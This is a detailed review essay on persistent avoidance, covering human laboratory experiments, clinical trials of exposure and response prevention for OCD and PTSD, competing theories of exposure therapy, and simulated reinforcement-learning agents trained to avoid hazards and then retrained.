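In *The role of context in persistent avoidance and the predictive value* (Papalini, Ashoori and colleagues, 2021), forty-two people learned to avoid a shock by pressing a button in one context, then went through response prevention, with the button removed, in another. When the button came back, people tested in the original context avoided more than those tested where they had learned that the danger was gone. Both groups had the button back at the test, so the experiment shows that changing the surroundings brings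 back more avoidance, but it does not isolate the effect of the button itself.

This effect can occur without blocking. In Urcelay, Symmons and colleagues' *Renewal of Instrumental Avoidance in Humans*, participants could still respond during extinction in a second context, yet they avoided more when they returned to the first.

If the option to avoid is part of the context, strict response prevention has the disadvantage of teaching people about safety in a situation unlike everyday life, where they can nearly always avoid. Treanor and Barry suggest allowing patients to avoid a few times in the last sessions of exposure therapy. By then the signal has lost most of its threat, so there is little threat left for avoidance to preserve, and patients learn about safety with the option available. This proposal is based on learning theory and has not been tested as a treatment. It could also teach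 patients that they still need their precautions.

### When avoiding costs nothing

More simply, people might click again because clicking had no penalty and nobody had told them that the shock was off for good.

A click is worthwhile if

p × L > c

where p is the chance of a shock without the click, L is how bad the shock would be, and c is the cost of clicking. Take someone who clicked on every training trial. By the end of the shorter treatment they had seen the blue lamp 10 times without protection, with 2 shocks. Going by that record, the chance of a shock is 20%. After the longer treatment it is 2 in 14, or about 14%. If a shock is worth −10, as in the worked example, not clicking loses 2 points on average in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Both are worse than a free click. If each click cost 3 points, the same person would stop clicking without any change in what they believed.

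Further safe trials make p smaller, but a free click remains worthwhile as long as there is any doubt. Vervliet and Indekeu similarly write that treatment might have to eliminate fear completely and keep it from coming back to prevent the return of low-cost avoidance. They compare the button to carrying anxiety pills, a precaution so easy that a therapist may not notice it.

In a later experiment, avoidance hardly returned. Vervliet, Lange and Milad (2017), in *Temporal dynamics of relief in avoidance conditioning and fear extinction*, again removed the button while fear extinguished, but they made several changes to the design:

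- They tested people 24 hours later instead of immediately.
- They carried out extinction in a separate context, and tested people both there and in the original one.
- At the test, they charged money for avoiding.

These changes were made together, so the experiment cannot show which one kept avoidance low. The charge is the most likely reason, because a day's delay and a return to the original context usually bring fear back and so should have increased avoidance.

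That would make the result less encouraging than it looks. Charging people to click during the test can stop them from clicking even if they still think a shock is possible. To find out what blocking contributes, researchers would need to vary the charge and the blocking separately, then test whether everyone still expects a shock when no button is available.

Giving avoidance a downside during treatment might help more, because a person who sometimes chooses not to avoid finds out that no shock comes. But this is not guaranteed to work, since many rats in the platform task kept avoiding even though it meant missing food.

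Vervliet and colleagues also asked people how pleasant their relief was when an expected shock did not come. Relief was strong at first and faded as the safe trials continued, much as a prediction error would. *Further characterization of relief dynamics* describes the proposal that this relief rewards avoidance. If so, the absence of a shock can act as a reward even when the warning signal stays on.

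In people who tolerated distress poorly, the relief did not fade. The researchers suggest that this lasting relief keeps rewarding avoidance that is no longer useful. Consistent with this, Papalini and colleagues found that people who experienced the relief as more pleasant during training later avoided more persistently.

### Avoidance that works only some of the time

In everyday life, avoidance often fails. In *Negative Reinforcement Rate and Persistent Avoidance Following Response-Prevention Extinction*, Zuj, Xia and colleagues give the example of a socially anxious person who avoids eye contact at a party but gets talked to anyway. They divided 99 students into three equal groups. Pressing the spacebar cancelled a shock every time for one group, half the time for another, and never for the third.

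After training, the researchers switched the shock off and left the spacebar available for 20 trials with the warning shape. They then removed the option for 8 trials and restored it for 4. Averaged over all three groups, people pressed on the following proportions of trials:

| Phase | Warning shape | Safe shape |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance training | 72% | 36% |
| Shock off, spacebar available | 58% | 28% |
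| After response prevention | 46% | 24% |

Avoidance was lower after the blocked phase, but this doesn't show that blocking reduced it. People were already pressing less before the blocking began, and every group had the blocking, so there was no comparison group. The 58% is an average over 20 trials, so pressing may have been close to 46% by the last of them.

Zuj and colleagues conclude that avoidance is harder to treat if it used to work every time. Their groups differed in that direction after the blocked phase, but not significantly. The evidence is clearer for extinction without blocking. In a 2017 experiment by Weike Xia and colleagues, which Zuj and colleagues summarise, people kept avoiding for longer if their avoidance had been more effective. On this basis, Zuj and colleagues suggest letting patients' avoidance fail occasionally before treatment, but their own data give little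 support for this.

The participants' expectations are more informative. When the shocks stopped, expectations of shock fell fastest in the group whose presses had never worked. These people had no reason to credit the spacebar for the absence of shock, so they could learn that the warning shape was now safe. In terms of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, pressing did not cancel the threat from the shape, so the full prediction error remained.

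Even so, this group expected the shock more when they could no longer press. They might have begun to think that pressing worked, since the shocks had stopped while they were doing it. Or, like the rats that lost their barrier, they might have taken the change as a sign that the shocks would resume.

People can learn when avoidance is useless if the cues are clear enough. In a 2026 brain-imaging study, *The Neural Basis of Avoidance Learning and Its Relation to Safety Processing*, one warning signal came before a shock that participants could avoid, and another came before a shock they could not. As the avoidance phase went on, participants responded more to the first signal and less to the second.

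### A harmless tone in place of the shock

Extinction leaves the warning signal ambiguous, because sometimes a shock has followed it and sometimes nothing has. Some researchers have tried to reduce this ambiguity by replacing the shock with a new, harmless event. Earlier work had found that this reduced learned fear, and in *Testing a novelty-based extinction procedure for the reduction of conditioned avoidance*, Krypotos and Engelhard (2018) tested whether it also reduced avoidance.

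Forty-six people learned that a shock followed one of two spider pictures and that they could avoid it by pressing a button. The researchers then made the button unavailable and stopped the shocks. During this phase, a tone followed the picture in the experimental group, while nothing followed it in the control group. The researchers then gave everyone three unexpected shocks and restored the button. Avoidance and fear returned to a similar extent in both groups.

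The three shocks made this a hard test because they were real evidence that the danger might be back, so pressing again was reasonable. The experiment also did not measure bodily fear and followed people only briefly. Still, the latent-cause theory gives a reason the tone might not help, since a surprising new event could encourage people to form a separate memory.

### Habits and small evasions

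These experiments trained people too briefly to show much about habit. In *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, Sallie, Casero and colleagues (2025) tested 443 adults online for habitual avoidance. Participants could prevent an unpleasant sound, either a scream or metal scraping on slate, by pressing the correct key within a second. The researchers then turned one of the sounds down to 15% of its volume and tested whether people still responded to its cue.

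People continued to respond more to this cue than to a control cue. Those with a larger difference between the two reported stronger urges to respond (a correlation of 0.28) and somewhat more anxiety and depression. The researchers call this persistence a habit, but some of these people may have been avoiding the sound on purpose, since even a quiet scream may be slightly unpleasant and pressing a key takes almost no effort. A stricter test would make the outcome entirely harmless or give people a reason not to respond.

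Recording avoidance as a button press also misses partial avoidance. *The CogLearn Toolkit for Unity*, a 2025 paper, describes five experiments in virtual reality that measured how far people stayed from the warning signal. During extinction, the researchers told participants to approach it. Avoidance fell, but in several experiments people still kept some extra distance. A yes-or-no measure could have counted them as fully compliant. The same problem may arise in therapy when a patient follows the instructions but still partly avoids what they fear.

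### Mild shocks and healthy volunteers

The volunteers in these experiments had little to fear, because they had agreed to the shock, helped to choose its strength, and knew they could leave. Solomon's dogs had none of these choices, and their avoidance was much harder to end. Researchers cannot ethically give people shocks as severe as the dogs received, so these experiments cannot show how well response prevention works after a terrifying experience. Some researchers are trying outcomes closer to real complaints. For example, *Costly pain avoidance and its impact on the modulation and extinction* uses pain in the internal organs, and avoiding it carries a risk of unpredictable pain.

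Training is also very short, as eight trials with a button take a few minutes. Longer training made avoidance harder to treat in the platform task, and no human experiment here covers a comparable range of training lengths.

Patients may also learn differently. Vervliet and Indekeu excluded people with psychiatric conditions, as did Sallie and colleagues. De Kleine, Hutschemaekers and colleagues (2023), in *Impaired action-safety learning and excessive relief during avoidance in patients*, found that people with anxiety disorders had more trouble learning that an action made them safe, and felt excessive relief when they avoided. If so, patients may be less able to tell which precautions work, and may find all of them more rewarding. Dymond cites a 2014 experiment in which patients with OCD kept up a well-practised avoidance response after the aversive event was no longer a threat, but also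 cites a 2018 study that casts doubt on this.

In the laboratory, a shock comes within seconds or not at all, so when avoidance is blocked, the person quickly finds out whether the shock will come. But many patients fear something that a session cannot rule out, such as an illness that would take years to appear. Dymond considers laboratory response prevention a close imitation of therapy, but he found little research on whether people's behavior in such tasks predicts how they do in treatment.

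## Clinical trials of flooding and of exposure with response prevention

Foa, Liebowitz and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Exposure and Ritual Prevention, Clomipramine, and Their Combination*, treated people who had had OCD for an average of 16 years, far longer than any rat or volunteer in the experiments had practised avoidance. Clinical trials can therefore show whether facing a feared situation without escape helps people with severe, long-standing avoidance. They show less clearly why it helps, because most test exposure and response prevention together.

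### From implosive therapy to ERP

In the late 1950s the American psychologist Thomas Stampfl began treating patients with what he called implosive therapy. He reasoned from Mowrer's theory that fear should fade if a therapist aroused it fully and the patient did not escape. Stampfl asked patients to imagine the feared scene while he described it at length and in exaggerated form, often adding psychoanalytic themes, such as punishment or rejection, that he suspected lay behind the fear. Therapists who used flooding kept the long, intense exposure, mostly dropped the psychoanalytic themes, and often used real objects and places.

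The main alternative was systematic desensitization, which Joseph Wolpe had introduced in the 1950s. Patients relaxed and imagined a mild version of what they feared, then worked up to more frightening versions in small steps. Researchers soon compared the two approaches, mostly on volunteers who were afraid of snakes or mice, and the results conflicted. By 1970, desensitization had done worse than imagined flooding in one experiment and worse than real-life exposure with response prevention in another. It had done better than flooding in two experiments, and there was no significant difference in two more.

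Clinicians regarded OCD as untreatable until the mid-1960s, and desensitization did not help people who had it. In *The Efficacy of Exposure Therapy for Anxiety-Related Disorders and Its Underlying Mechanisms*, Foa and McLean (2016) date the breakthrough to 1966, when Victor Meyer reported success with two patients. They lived on a hospital ward, where they had to face what distressed them while staff prevented their rituals, for instance by turning off the water in a patient's room. Meyer's team eventually treated 15 patients, of whom 10 did very well and the others improved somewhat. Only two had relapsed five years later. Meyer had no control group, but no earlier treatment had worked for OCD.

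Meyer's ward is the closest human therapy has come to the barrier that kept rats from avoiding. Therapists have since given up physical blocking because they consider it too coercive. Patients may also learn the wrong lesson from it. Someone who stops washing because the water is off may start again when it comes back on, as many rats resumed avoiding once the barrier was removed. In present-day ERP, patients have access to water and choose not to wash.

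### A course of ERP for contamination fears

The programme in the 2005 trial began with two planning sessions. Patients then had a two-hour session every weekday for three weeks, with up to two hours of homework a day. In the fourth week the therapist visited them at home, and eight weekly follow-up sessions completed the treatment. Patients started with things that caused moderate distress and faced the most distressing ones by the sixth exposure session.

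One published case followed a similar plan. June, aged 26, had just finished a nursing degree but could not work as a nurse because of her washing. Her showers took 45 minutes, she washed her hands about 20 times a day for five minutes each time, and she used a bottle of alcohol a week to wipe things she thought were dirty. She feared that germs would make her or her husband ill. Her therapist asked how distressed she would be, from 0 to 100, if she touched various things and could not wash for a while:

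| Object | Expected distress |
|---|---|
| Outside doorknob of a public bathroom | 40 |
| Garbage in the kitchen sink | 50 |
| Inside doorknob of a public bathroom | 80 |
| Public toilet seat | 95 |
| Dog dirt or a dead animal | 100 |

June agreed not to wash at all for three days at a time. She could then take a ten-minute shower, which her husband timed, but afterwards she again had to touch something contaminated. Her husband also stopped reassuring her that she was clean, because reassurance can serve the same purpose as washing.

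On the sixth day the therapist took June to a dead cat by the roadside. She touched the street beside it, then rubbed her clothes, face and hair with a stone and a piece of paper from under the cat's tail. She did not have to touch the cat itself. Her anxiety was 99 at first, 90 after some minutes, and 55 to 60 when the session ended about 45 minutes later. For homework she took a stick and a pebble from the spot and touched them to her kitchen, her bed and the clothes in her dresser.

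The therapist had also asked how likely she was to fall ill if she touched feces and didn't wash. June said less than 25%. When the therapist pointed out that this could mean one time in four, she changed her answer to less than 1%. She already held a fairly accurate belief about the risk when she discussed it calmly, but she kept washing.

Craske, Treanor and colleagues (2014), in *Maximizing exposure therapy*, recommend a stricter check on predictions. Before each exercise, the patient writes down what they are most worried will happen and how likely it seems. Afterwards they write down whether it happened, how they know, and what they learned. For example, a patient might predict a 70% chance of vomiting within a day of touching a toilet seat, then review the prediction the next evening. June's fear of "some kind of illness" at no particular time is much harder to check.

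In the third week June moved to normal washing, which meant one ten-minute shower a day and up to five 30-second hand-washes when her hands were sticky or visibly dirty. A rat in an extinction experiment has nothing similar to learn, because it never needs to run again once the shock is off.

June improved but did not fully recover. At the fifteenth session her anxiety still peaked at 70. During follow-up she began to fear that she had hit pedestrians while driving, and her fear of dog dirt partly returned, so she needed several more weeks of exposure. Nine months after starting treatment she considered herself about 80% better.

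### Exposure alone, response prevention alone, and both

June's treatment combined two things that therapists can also give separately. In 1984 Edna Foa's group at Temple University tested them on patients with washing rituals, whom they assigned at random to exposure alone, response prevention alone, or both. Each treatment consisted of 15 daily two-hour sessions and a home visit. Foa and McLean summarise the results:

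| Treatment | Faces contaminants | Refrains from washing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure alone | Yes | No | Less anxiety near contaminants than with response prevention alone |
| Response prevention alone | No | Yes | Weaker urges to wash than with exposure alone |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Better than either alone on almost every measure |

All three groups had improved at the end of treatment and at follow-up, and the advantage of the combination was still there at follow-up.

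In most of the rat experiments, blocking seemed to work only by keeping the animal near the warning signal. The 1984 trial suggests that response prevention has a further effect in people. The difference may come from when the avoidance happens. A rat runs before the shock is due, so a closed door both stops the running and keeps the rat exposed to the signal. A washing ritual comes after contact, so a patient can have exposure without response prevention, by touching a door handle and then washing, or response prevention without exposure, by keeping away from door handles and not washing.

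Exposure alone probably works less well than exposure with response prevention because patients who still wash can credit the washing when they don't get ill. Patients given exposure alone still became less anxious, perhaps because their treatment included some response prevention. A patient who handles a contaminant for much of a two-hour session goes without washing for that long.

Response prevention alone lets patients find out what happens to the urge if they wait. *Treating obsessional problems using cognitive-behavioral therapy* describes experiments from 1976 in which Rachman and colleagues found that performing a ritual immediately reduced discomfort and the urge to do more. Both also faded without the ritual, but more slowly. Another explanation, from Mowrer's theory, is that a patient who doesn't wash gets no relief to reward the washing.

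As in Solomon's experiment on dogs, the combined group may have done better only because it received more treatment. But the amount of treatment cannot easily explain why each single treatment beat the other on a different measure.

A 2011 experiment by Rachman and colleagues complicates the case against washing. Some people with contamination fears used a hygienic wipe after each exposure, and their fear and disgust returned no more than in people who had no wipes. Craske and colleagues suggest that how much harm a precaution does depends on how much of the expected danger it removes. A quick wipe might leave most of the expected danger in place for someone used to washing for much longer. Craske and colleagues still advise patients to give up such precautions, at once if they are willing and otherwise gradually.

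Foa's group had also tested whether it helps to imagine the feared disaster. In a 1980 trial, patients with checking rituals spent each session either on two hours of real-life exposure or on 90 minutes of imagining disasters and 30 minutes of real-life exposure. Both groups refrained from rituals and improved equally, but more patients relapsed in the group that had only real-life exposure. A 1995 trial found no such long-term benefit from imagining disasters, though its patients did so for only 30 minutes at a time.

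### ERP compared with clomipramine

Foa and colleagues compared ERP, clomipramine (an antidepressant that also reduces OCD symptoms), the two combined, and a placebo pill. Interviewers who did not know which treatment each patient had received rated symptoms on the Yale-Brown Obsessive Compulsive Scale, which runs from 0 to 40. Patients needed a score of at least 16 to enter the trial. "Responded" means that the interviewer judged the patient much or very much improved after 12 weeks.

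| | ERP | Clomipramine | Both | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the treatment | 37 | 47 | 33 | 32 |
| Started it | 29 | 36 | 31 | 26 |
| Dropped out after starting | 8 (28%) | 9 (25%) | 12 (39%) | 6 (23%) |
| Responded, of those who started | 62% | 42% | 70% | 8% |
| Responded, of those who finished | 86% | 48% | 79% | 10% |
| Mean score before treatment | 24.6 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
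| Mean score after 12 weeks | 11.0 | 18.2 | 10.5 | 22.2 |

After treatment, the average symptom score of patients who had exposure with response prevention (ERP) was too low to qualify for the trial, while the average for those on clomipramine alone was still high enough. ERP was significantly better than clomipramine on all symptom scales. However, among patients who had started treatment, the difference in response rates (62% with ERP and 42% with clomipramine) was not statistically significant.

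Eighteen patients responded to ERP, which is 86% of those who finished treatment, 62% of those who started it and 49% of those assigned to it. For someone deciding whether to offer ERP, the 49% figure is a better guide than the 86% figure.

Adding clomipramine to ERP made no significant difference, but the trial was not a good test of the combination. Clomipramine takes four to six weeks to work, and by then the daily exposure sessions were over. Patients in the combined group also took lower doses than those who took the drug alone.

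A more serious problem is that ERP patients had about 30 hours of exposure sessions in three weeks, while patients on pills saw a psychiatrist for half an hour a week. Other trials gave the comparison group equal attention. *Controlled trial of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (1997) assigned 18 patients to about 15 hours of either ERP or anxiety management, and ERP did better. A larger 2008 trial led by Helen Blair Simpson added 17 sessions of either ERP or stress management for patients who still had symptoms despite medication. ERP again did better, but most patients who received it still had more than minimal symptoms.

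*Response Versus Remission in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Simpson, Huppert and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes response, a drop in symptoms, from remission, in which few symptoms remain. A patient whose score falls from 30 to 18 has improved a great deal but could still enter the 2005 trial.

### Effect sizes, refusal and relapse

Jacoby and Abramowitz (2016), in *Inhibitory learning approaches to exposure therapy*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis with an average effect of 1.39, which they describe as a comparison of scores before and after treatment. The effect is given as Hedges's g, a difference in means divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A value above 0.8 usually counts as large.

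In the 2005 trial, patients who had ERP improved by 13.6 points, which is 2.8 times the standard deviation of their initial scores. Their final scores were 11.2 points lower than the placebo group's, or about 1.6 standard deviations of the final scores. The difference from placebo is the better measure of ERP's effect, since some patients improve with any treatment.

Jacoby and Abramowitz also report that 14–31% of patients do not respond to ERP, and that up to 50–60% of those who do respond relapse at least partly. These figures come from studies published between 2005 and 2013, and the evidence is limited because fewer than a fifth of the studies in the 2012 meta-analysis reported any follow-up.

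Patients can relapse after ERP, just as avoidance can return in rats and volunteers. Unlike the rats and volunteers, patients go on living with their triggers, so each door handle they touch can be another safe trial or another occasion to wash. Continued support seems to help. In one study, a week of daily sessions on preventing relapse, followed by eight weekly ten-minute phone calls, gave better long-term results than a week of free association. OCD symptoms also tend to return when patients stop medication, and clinicians generally consider the effects of ERP longer-lasting than those of medication.

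Many people never start treatment. Foa and colleagues screened 833 people, of whom 372 might have qualified but declined to take part. Of these, about as many declined because they did not want ERP (54) as because they did not want clomipramine (56). Of the eight patients who dropped out of ERP, five disliked the exposure and one got worse.

Dropout also seems to depend on the clinic. Six patients (54%) dropped out of ERP in New York, where the team specialised in medication, compared with only two (13%) in Philadelphia, where the team specialised in ERP. The numbers are small, but tolerability may depend partly on the therapist. Exposure may not be the main reason for dropout. In *Cognitive therapy and exposure in vivo* (1995), a trial with 71 patients, seven dropped out of exposure with response prevention and seven out of cognitive therapy, which works on patients' beliefs.

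### Flooding compared with graded exposure

Rachman and colleagues published the first randomized trial of ERP in 1971, with ten OCD patients. After relaxation therapy, some patients worked up to their worst fears gradually, while others faced the most distressing situation from the start. Both versions worked better than relaxation, and the benefits lasted for two years. The versions did not differ significantly, but patients preferred the gradual one.

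The trial had so few patients that it could have missed a large difference. The comparison was also uneven, because only the graded group watched the therapist do each exercise first. The trial provides some evidence that flooding is no worse than graded exposure, but no evidence that it is better.

Therapists grade exposure mainly so that patients will agree to it and stay in treatment. Patients can still move quickly to the harder items. June faced the dead cat on her sixth day, and therapists recommend reaching the worst item early so that there is time to repeat it. Present-day ERP therefore differs from flooding mostly in the first few sessions.

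The spacing of ERP sessions also seems flexible. Foa and McLean report that two sessions a week worked as well as daily ones, at the end of treatment and at follow-up. Spacing also made little difference in rats that were prevented from making the avoidance response.

### Prolonged exposure for traumatic memories

In the 1980s Foa's group adapted exposure to treat post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with PTSD avoid reminders of a terrible event and often believe that thinking about it will make them lose control. The treatment, called prolonged exposure, takes 8 to 15 sessions of about 90 minutes. Patients describe their worst memory aloud for around 40 minutes and then discuss it with the therapist. Between sessions they listen to a recording of their account and visit safe places they have been avoiding.

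In exposure therapy for trauma, there is usually no ritual to prevent, and the feared event has already happened. The patient tests whether it is dangerous to remember the event or to be in places that resemble the scene.

In a 1999 trial with 97 women who had survived an assault, 32% of those who received prolonged exposure still had PTSD afterwards, compared with 40% after stress inoculation, which teaches ways to manage anxiety, and 41% after both together. All three groups did better than women on a waiting list. A later trial with 171 women found that adding work on patients' beliefs to prolonged exposure did not improve the results. But most comparisons of prolonged exposure with other established PTSD treatments have found no significant difference. One such treatment, cognitive processing therapy, sometimes involves writing about the trauma but relies much less on exposure, so prolonged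 exposure may be one of several effective ways to treat PTSD.

Shorter exposure may also be enough. In a randomized pilot study with 39 patients, 20 minutes of describing the memory worked as well as 40. A larger study without random assignment found no difference between 30 and 60 minutes.

### Emotional processing

These results bear on the theory that shaped exposure therapy for decades. In *Emotional Processing of Fear*, Foa and Kozak (1986) propose that a fear is a network in memory that links a situation, the person's responses, and the meaning of both. Their example is a person running ahead of someone with a stick, which could be a baton in a relay race or a club in an attack. The scene and the movements are much the same in both cases, but only the attack means danger.

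On this theory, exposure must activate the network, because an inactive memory cannot change, and supply information that contradicts part of it. Foa and Kozak named three signs that this is happening: the patient is afraid at the start, the fear falls during the session, and it starts lower at the next session. This is why June's therapist kept asking for a number and stayed by the cat until the number had fallen.

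The evidence for the first sign is fairly good. In several early studies, phobic patients whose hearts beat faster at the start of treatment benefited more. But in a study of 50 OCD patients, those who were more afraid in the first exposure sessions did worse.

Evidence for the second sign, a fall in fear during sessions, is weak. In a 1988 study of 14 OCD patients, fear fell during sessions, but the size of the fall did not predict who improved. Other studies have found the same, and Jacoby and Abramowitz cite several in which patients improved although their fear did not fall during exposure. By 2006, Foa and her colleagues no longer considered a fall within sessions critical.

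A fall in fear between sessions predicts improvement more often than a fall during a session. But a patient who is less afraid of the same object each week is already improving by most people's standards, so this is close to using improvement to predict itself. In a more informative experiment, 16 OCD patients held a contaminated object while either concentrating on it or playing a video game. Fear fell during the session in both conditions, but less of it had returned the next day in patients who had concentrated first. This suggests that calming down and learning something that lasts are different processes.

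Foa and Kozak's original theory held that exposure changes the old network. In 1996 Foa and Richard McNally proposed instead that exposure builds a competing network, and that the old one survives and can cause a relapse. This revision brought the theory close to its main rival.

### Inhibitory learning

Craske and colleagues start from the premise that the old memory survives exposure. On their account, exposure teaches the patient a second association, that the trigger is not followed by harm, and this inhibits the first. The therapist's task is to make the second association strong and easy to recall, and whether the patient is calm at the end of the session matters little.

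One of their cases shows how this changes the treatment. Roberto, a father of two, had unwanted images of suffocating his baby son and avoided being alone with his children. He never wanted to hurt them. He predicted an 80% chance that he would try to strangle the boy if he rested a hand on the sleeping boy's neck for ten minutes. The therapist chose ten minutes because Roberto did not expect harm in a shorter time, and he was to stay for the full time however anxious he felt. Afterwards he wrote that his hand had never tightened.

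Under emotional processing theory, at least in its original form, Roberto would have continued until his fear dropped. The two accounts also differ about reassurance. June's therapist led her to lower her estimate from 25% to 1% before treatment. This may have made the exposure easier to accept, but on the inhibitory account it also left her less to learn. Craske and colleagues save such discussion until after the exercise, when it can help the patient remember the result.

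They make several other recommendations, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Recommendation | Evidence that Craske and colleagues cite |
|---|---|
| Continue until the patient no longer expects harm | Better than standard exposure in one study of feared bodily sensations |
| Vary the objects and the order | Helped people afraid of spiders and of heights; only a trend for contamination |
| Practise in several places | Helped in some experiments, but not in one with rats and one with people |
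| Give up precautions | Helped in some studies; later ones found no harm from keeping them |

Much of the support comes from Craske's own laboratory, just as much of the support for emotional processing comes from Foa's. Most of it also concerns specific fears, such as spiders, in people who had not come for treatment. Jacoby and Abramowitz regard the approach as promising for OCD but still at an early stage. Few patients have a fear as testable as Roberto's. Some wash or arrange things because it feels "not right" to stop, and expect no particular harm. In one study of 20 OCD patients, those who could name what they feared improved more with ERP, which fits any account in which the treatment works by refuting a prediction.

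The advice to surprise the patient as much as possible also conflicts with latent-cause theory, which holds that a very large surprise leads the learner to store a separate memory and leave the old one unchanged. Craske and colleagues accept the separate memory as inevitable and try to strengthen it. If latent-cause theory is right, smaller surprises could sometimes change the original fear memory. A trial could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning patients to exercises that violate their expectations strongly or moderately, then measuring how much fear returns months later.

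### Patients can say no

The patients in the 2005 trial gave written consent after a full explanation and could leave at any time, whereas a rat cannot choose whether the door closes. Therapists who use ERP promise not to force an exposure or surprise the patient with one, and they ask the family to do the same.

An experimenter can count every rat confined behind the door, including those that would have refused. Trials of ERP exclude people who declined the treatment, so their success rates apply only to people willing to try it. The figures for those who finished also exclude people who dropped out because they could not bear it.

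Voluntary restraint also changes what patients learn. They know why they are doing the exercise and have usually heard that the risk is low, whereas a rat has to discover both the new rule and its limits. Because they could wash at any moment, patients also learn that the situation is safe while avoidance is still possible. Voluntary restraint may therefore carry over to daily life better than a barrier does, as Vervliet and Indekeu's experiments with volunteers suggested.

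Restraint is also easier to fake, even unintentionally. One patient with OCD had images of an animal attacking his girlfriend, and each time he quickly imagined himself as the victim instead, which eased his distress. This was a ritual that nobody else could see. Therapists depend on patients to report their rituals, and sometimes on relatives to report the visible ones. A trial can record that a patient received response prevention without measuring how much avoidance it prevented.

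### Symptoms and penalty estimates

The Yale-Brown scale measures how severe a patient's obsessions and compulsions are. Some researchers also ask patients how many minutes a day they spend on rituals, but *Individual, Group, and Multifamily Cognitive-Behavioral Treatments* notes that nobody has established how reliable these reports are. Neither method measures how likely the patient thinks harm is, or how bad they think it would be. Those two beliefs make up the penalty estimate that response prevention is supposed to correct.

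The few studies that looked at beliefs had mixed results. In PTSD, patients' negative beliefs about themselves and the world tended to change before their symptoms did. In OCD, one study found that changes in beliefs about things like responsibility and perfectionism did not explain the later drop in symptoms. But according to Foa and McLean, that study did not measure the beliefs that matter in their theory, which are about how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

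Asking patients for a probability would help, but June's answers show it would not be enough. Before treatment began, she put the risk of illness below 1%, yet she still washed for hours. Either her behavior depended on a different, less accessible estimate, or she washed for a reason other than the risk. Researchers would need to ask while the patient is holding the contaminant and cannot wash, just as Lovibond and colleagues tested volunteers without the button.

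Symptoms can also improve without a test of this kind. Patients on clomipramine alone improved by 8 points on the Yale-Brown scale, compared with 3 for those on placebo. Their psychiatrists encouraged them to face their fears but gave them no systematic exposure. The drug may have made them braver, so that they tested their beliefs on their own, or it may have reduced their distress without changing how much danger they expected.

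## Simulated reinforcement-learning agents forced to meet what they avoid

Researchers can read a simulated agent's penalty estimate directly, whereas they have to infer a patient's from what the patient says and does. They can also copy an avoidant agent and treat each copy differently.

### A lava corridor and a shock tile

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to avoid part of a small grid world and then tried to undo the avoidance. Each agent saw a 7-by-7 patch of squares and could turn left, turn right or move forward. Prasad used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat an action that brings more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely to repeat one that brings less.

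Prasad modelled seven disorders, two of which involve avoidance. In the anxiety condition, a valuable goal lay behind a corridor lined with lava. A second goal, worth 15% as much, was equally far away but had an open path to it. At every step, Prasad subtracted a penalty that grew with the share of the threats in the agent's view. Without this penalty, agents chose the valuable goal 73% of the time. Under four increasing penalties, this fell to 43%, 20%, 10% and 0%. Penalties of the same size and frequency but unrelated to the lava in view caused little or no avoidance.

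In the post-traumatic stress condition, a tile on the short route to the goal gave a shock, and a long detour went around it. After training with the strongest shock, the agents always took the detour.

### Removing the penalty or charging for the safe route

Prasad then kept training the most avoidant agents without the penalty. This is ordinary extinction for the shock tile but a little different for the lava corridor. Stepping into the lava still killed the agent, so a clumsy agent still had a reason to stay away.

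Most of the agents kept taking the detour to avoid the shock, which taught them nothing about whether it was still there. Agents that Prasad had rewarded for returning to a checkpoint, or for sitting on a "drug" tile, stopped once the reward was gone. The checkpoint agents could learn that the bonus had ended on their next visit. They were Prasad's model of OCD, yet they stopped checking without exposure treatment. Real patients do need that treatment, probably because their rituals are meant to prevent harm and the simulated checking was not.

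Prasad first tried to treat the avoidant agents by rewarding them for reaching the feared route. This failed because they never went there and so never received the reward. A penalty for using the safe route worked, and Prasad gradually reduced it to zero during training. The table shows how often agents chose the feared route afterwards, with the number of independent training runs in brackets.

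| Condition | Penalty kept | Penalty removed | Penalty removed, fading charge on the safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava corridor | 0.00 (5) | 0.20 (5) | 0.93 (15) |
| Shock tile | 0.00 (5) | 0.20 (5) | 0.90 (10) |

These averages probably combine agents that recovered fully with agents that did not recover at all. The reported confidence intervals are exactly what would result if one of five agents recovered after removal alone in each task, compared with 14 of 15 after the charge in the lava corridor and 9 of 10 in the shock-tile task. If so, differences this large would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time for the lava corridor and 2% for the shock tile, so the charge very likely helped. The recovery rate after removal alone is much less certain, since one recovery among five agents is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

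Prasad calls the treatment graded exposure with response prevention, but patients in the clinical version start with easy exercises and work up, while these agents faced the most pressure at the start. The safe route also stayed open throughout, so their responses weren't prevented. The penalty for taking that route is closer to the money that Vervliet and colleagues asked people to pay to avoid a shock, except that Prasad tested the agents after the penalty had gone.

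It is not obvious why the charge worked so much better than removal. Suppose the valuable goal is worth 1 and the charge, which started at 0.5, applies once per trip to the safe goal. Without the charge, the valuable goal is already worth 0.85 more than the safe one, and the charge only raises the difference to 1.35. But it also turns the safe goal from a gain of 0.15 into a loss of 0.35. The agent would then do better to wander than to go to the safe goal, and while wandering it may find the valuable one. If this explains the result, the treatment could fail in a world with a third option that is harmless and carries no charge, like the ledge that let the rat in the worked example go on avoiding.

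### Whether the agents relearned

Prasad concludes that the agents had genuinely relearned, because they kept choosing the feared route after the penalty on the safe route was removed. But an agent that stops taking the safe route while the penalty is in force never encounters that route without it. The agent may then take the feared route because its estimate of the safe route's value still includes the old penalty, in which case the treatment has replaced one avoidance with another.

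With the same numbers, suppose the agent permanently stops visiting the safe goal when the charge has fallen to 0.3. Its last trip there brought 0.15 − 0.3 = −0.15. Nothing corrects that figure, although the safe goal is worth +0.15 again once the charge is gone.

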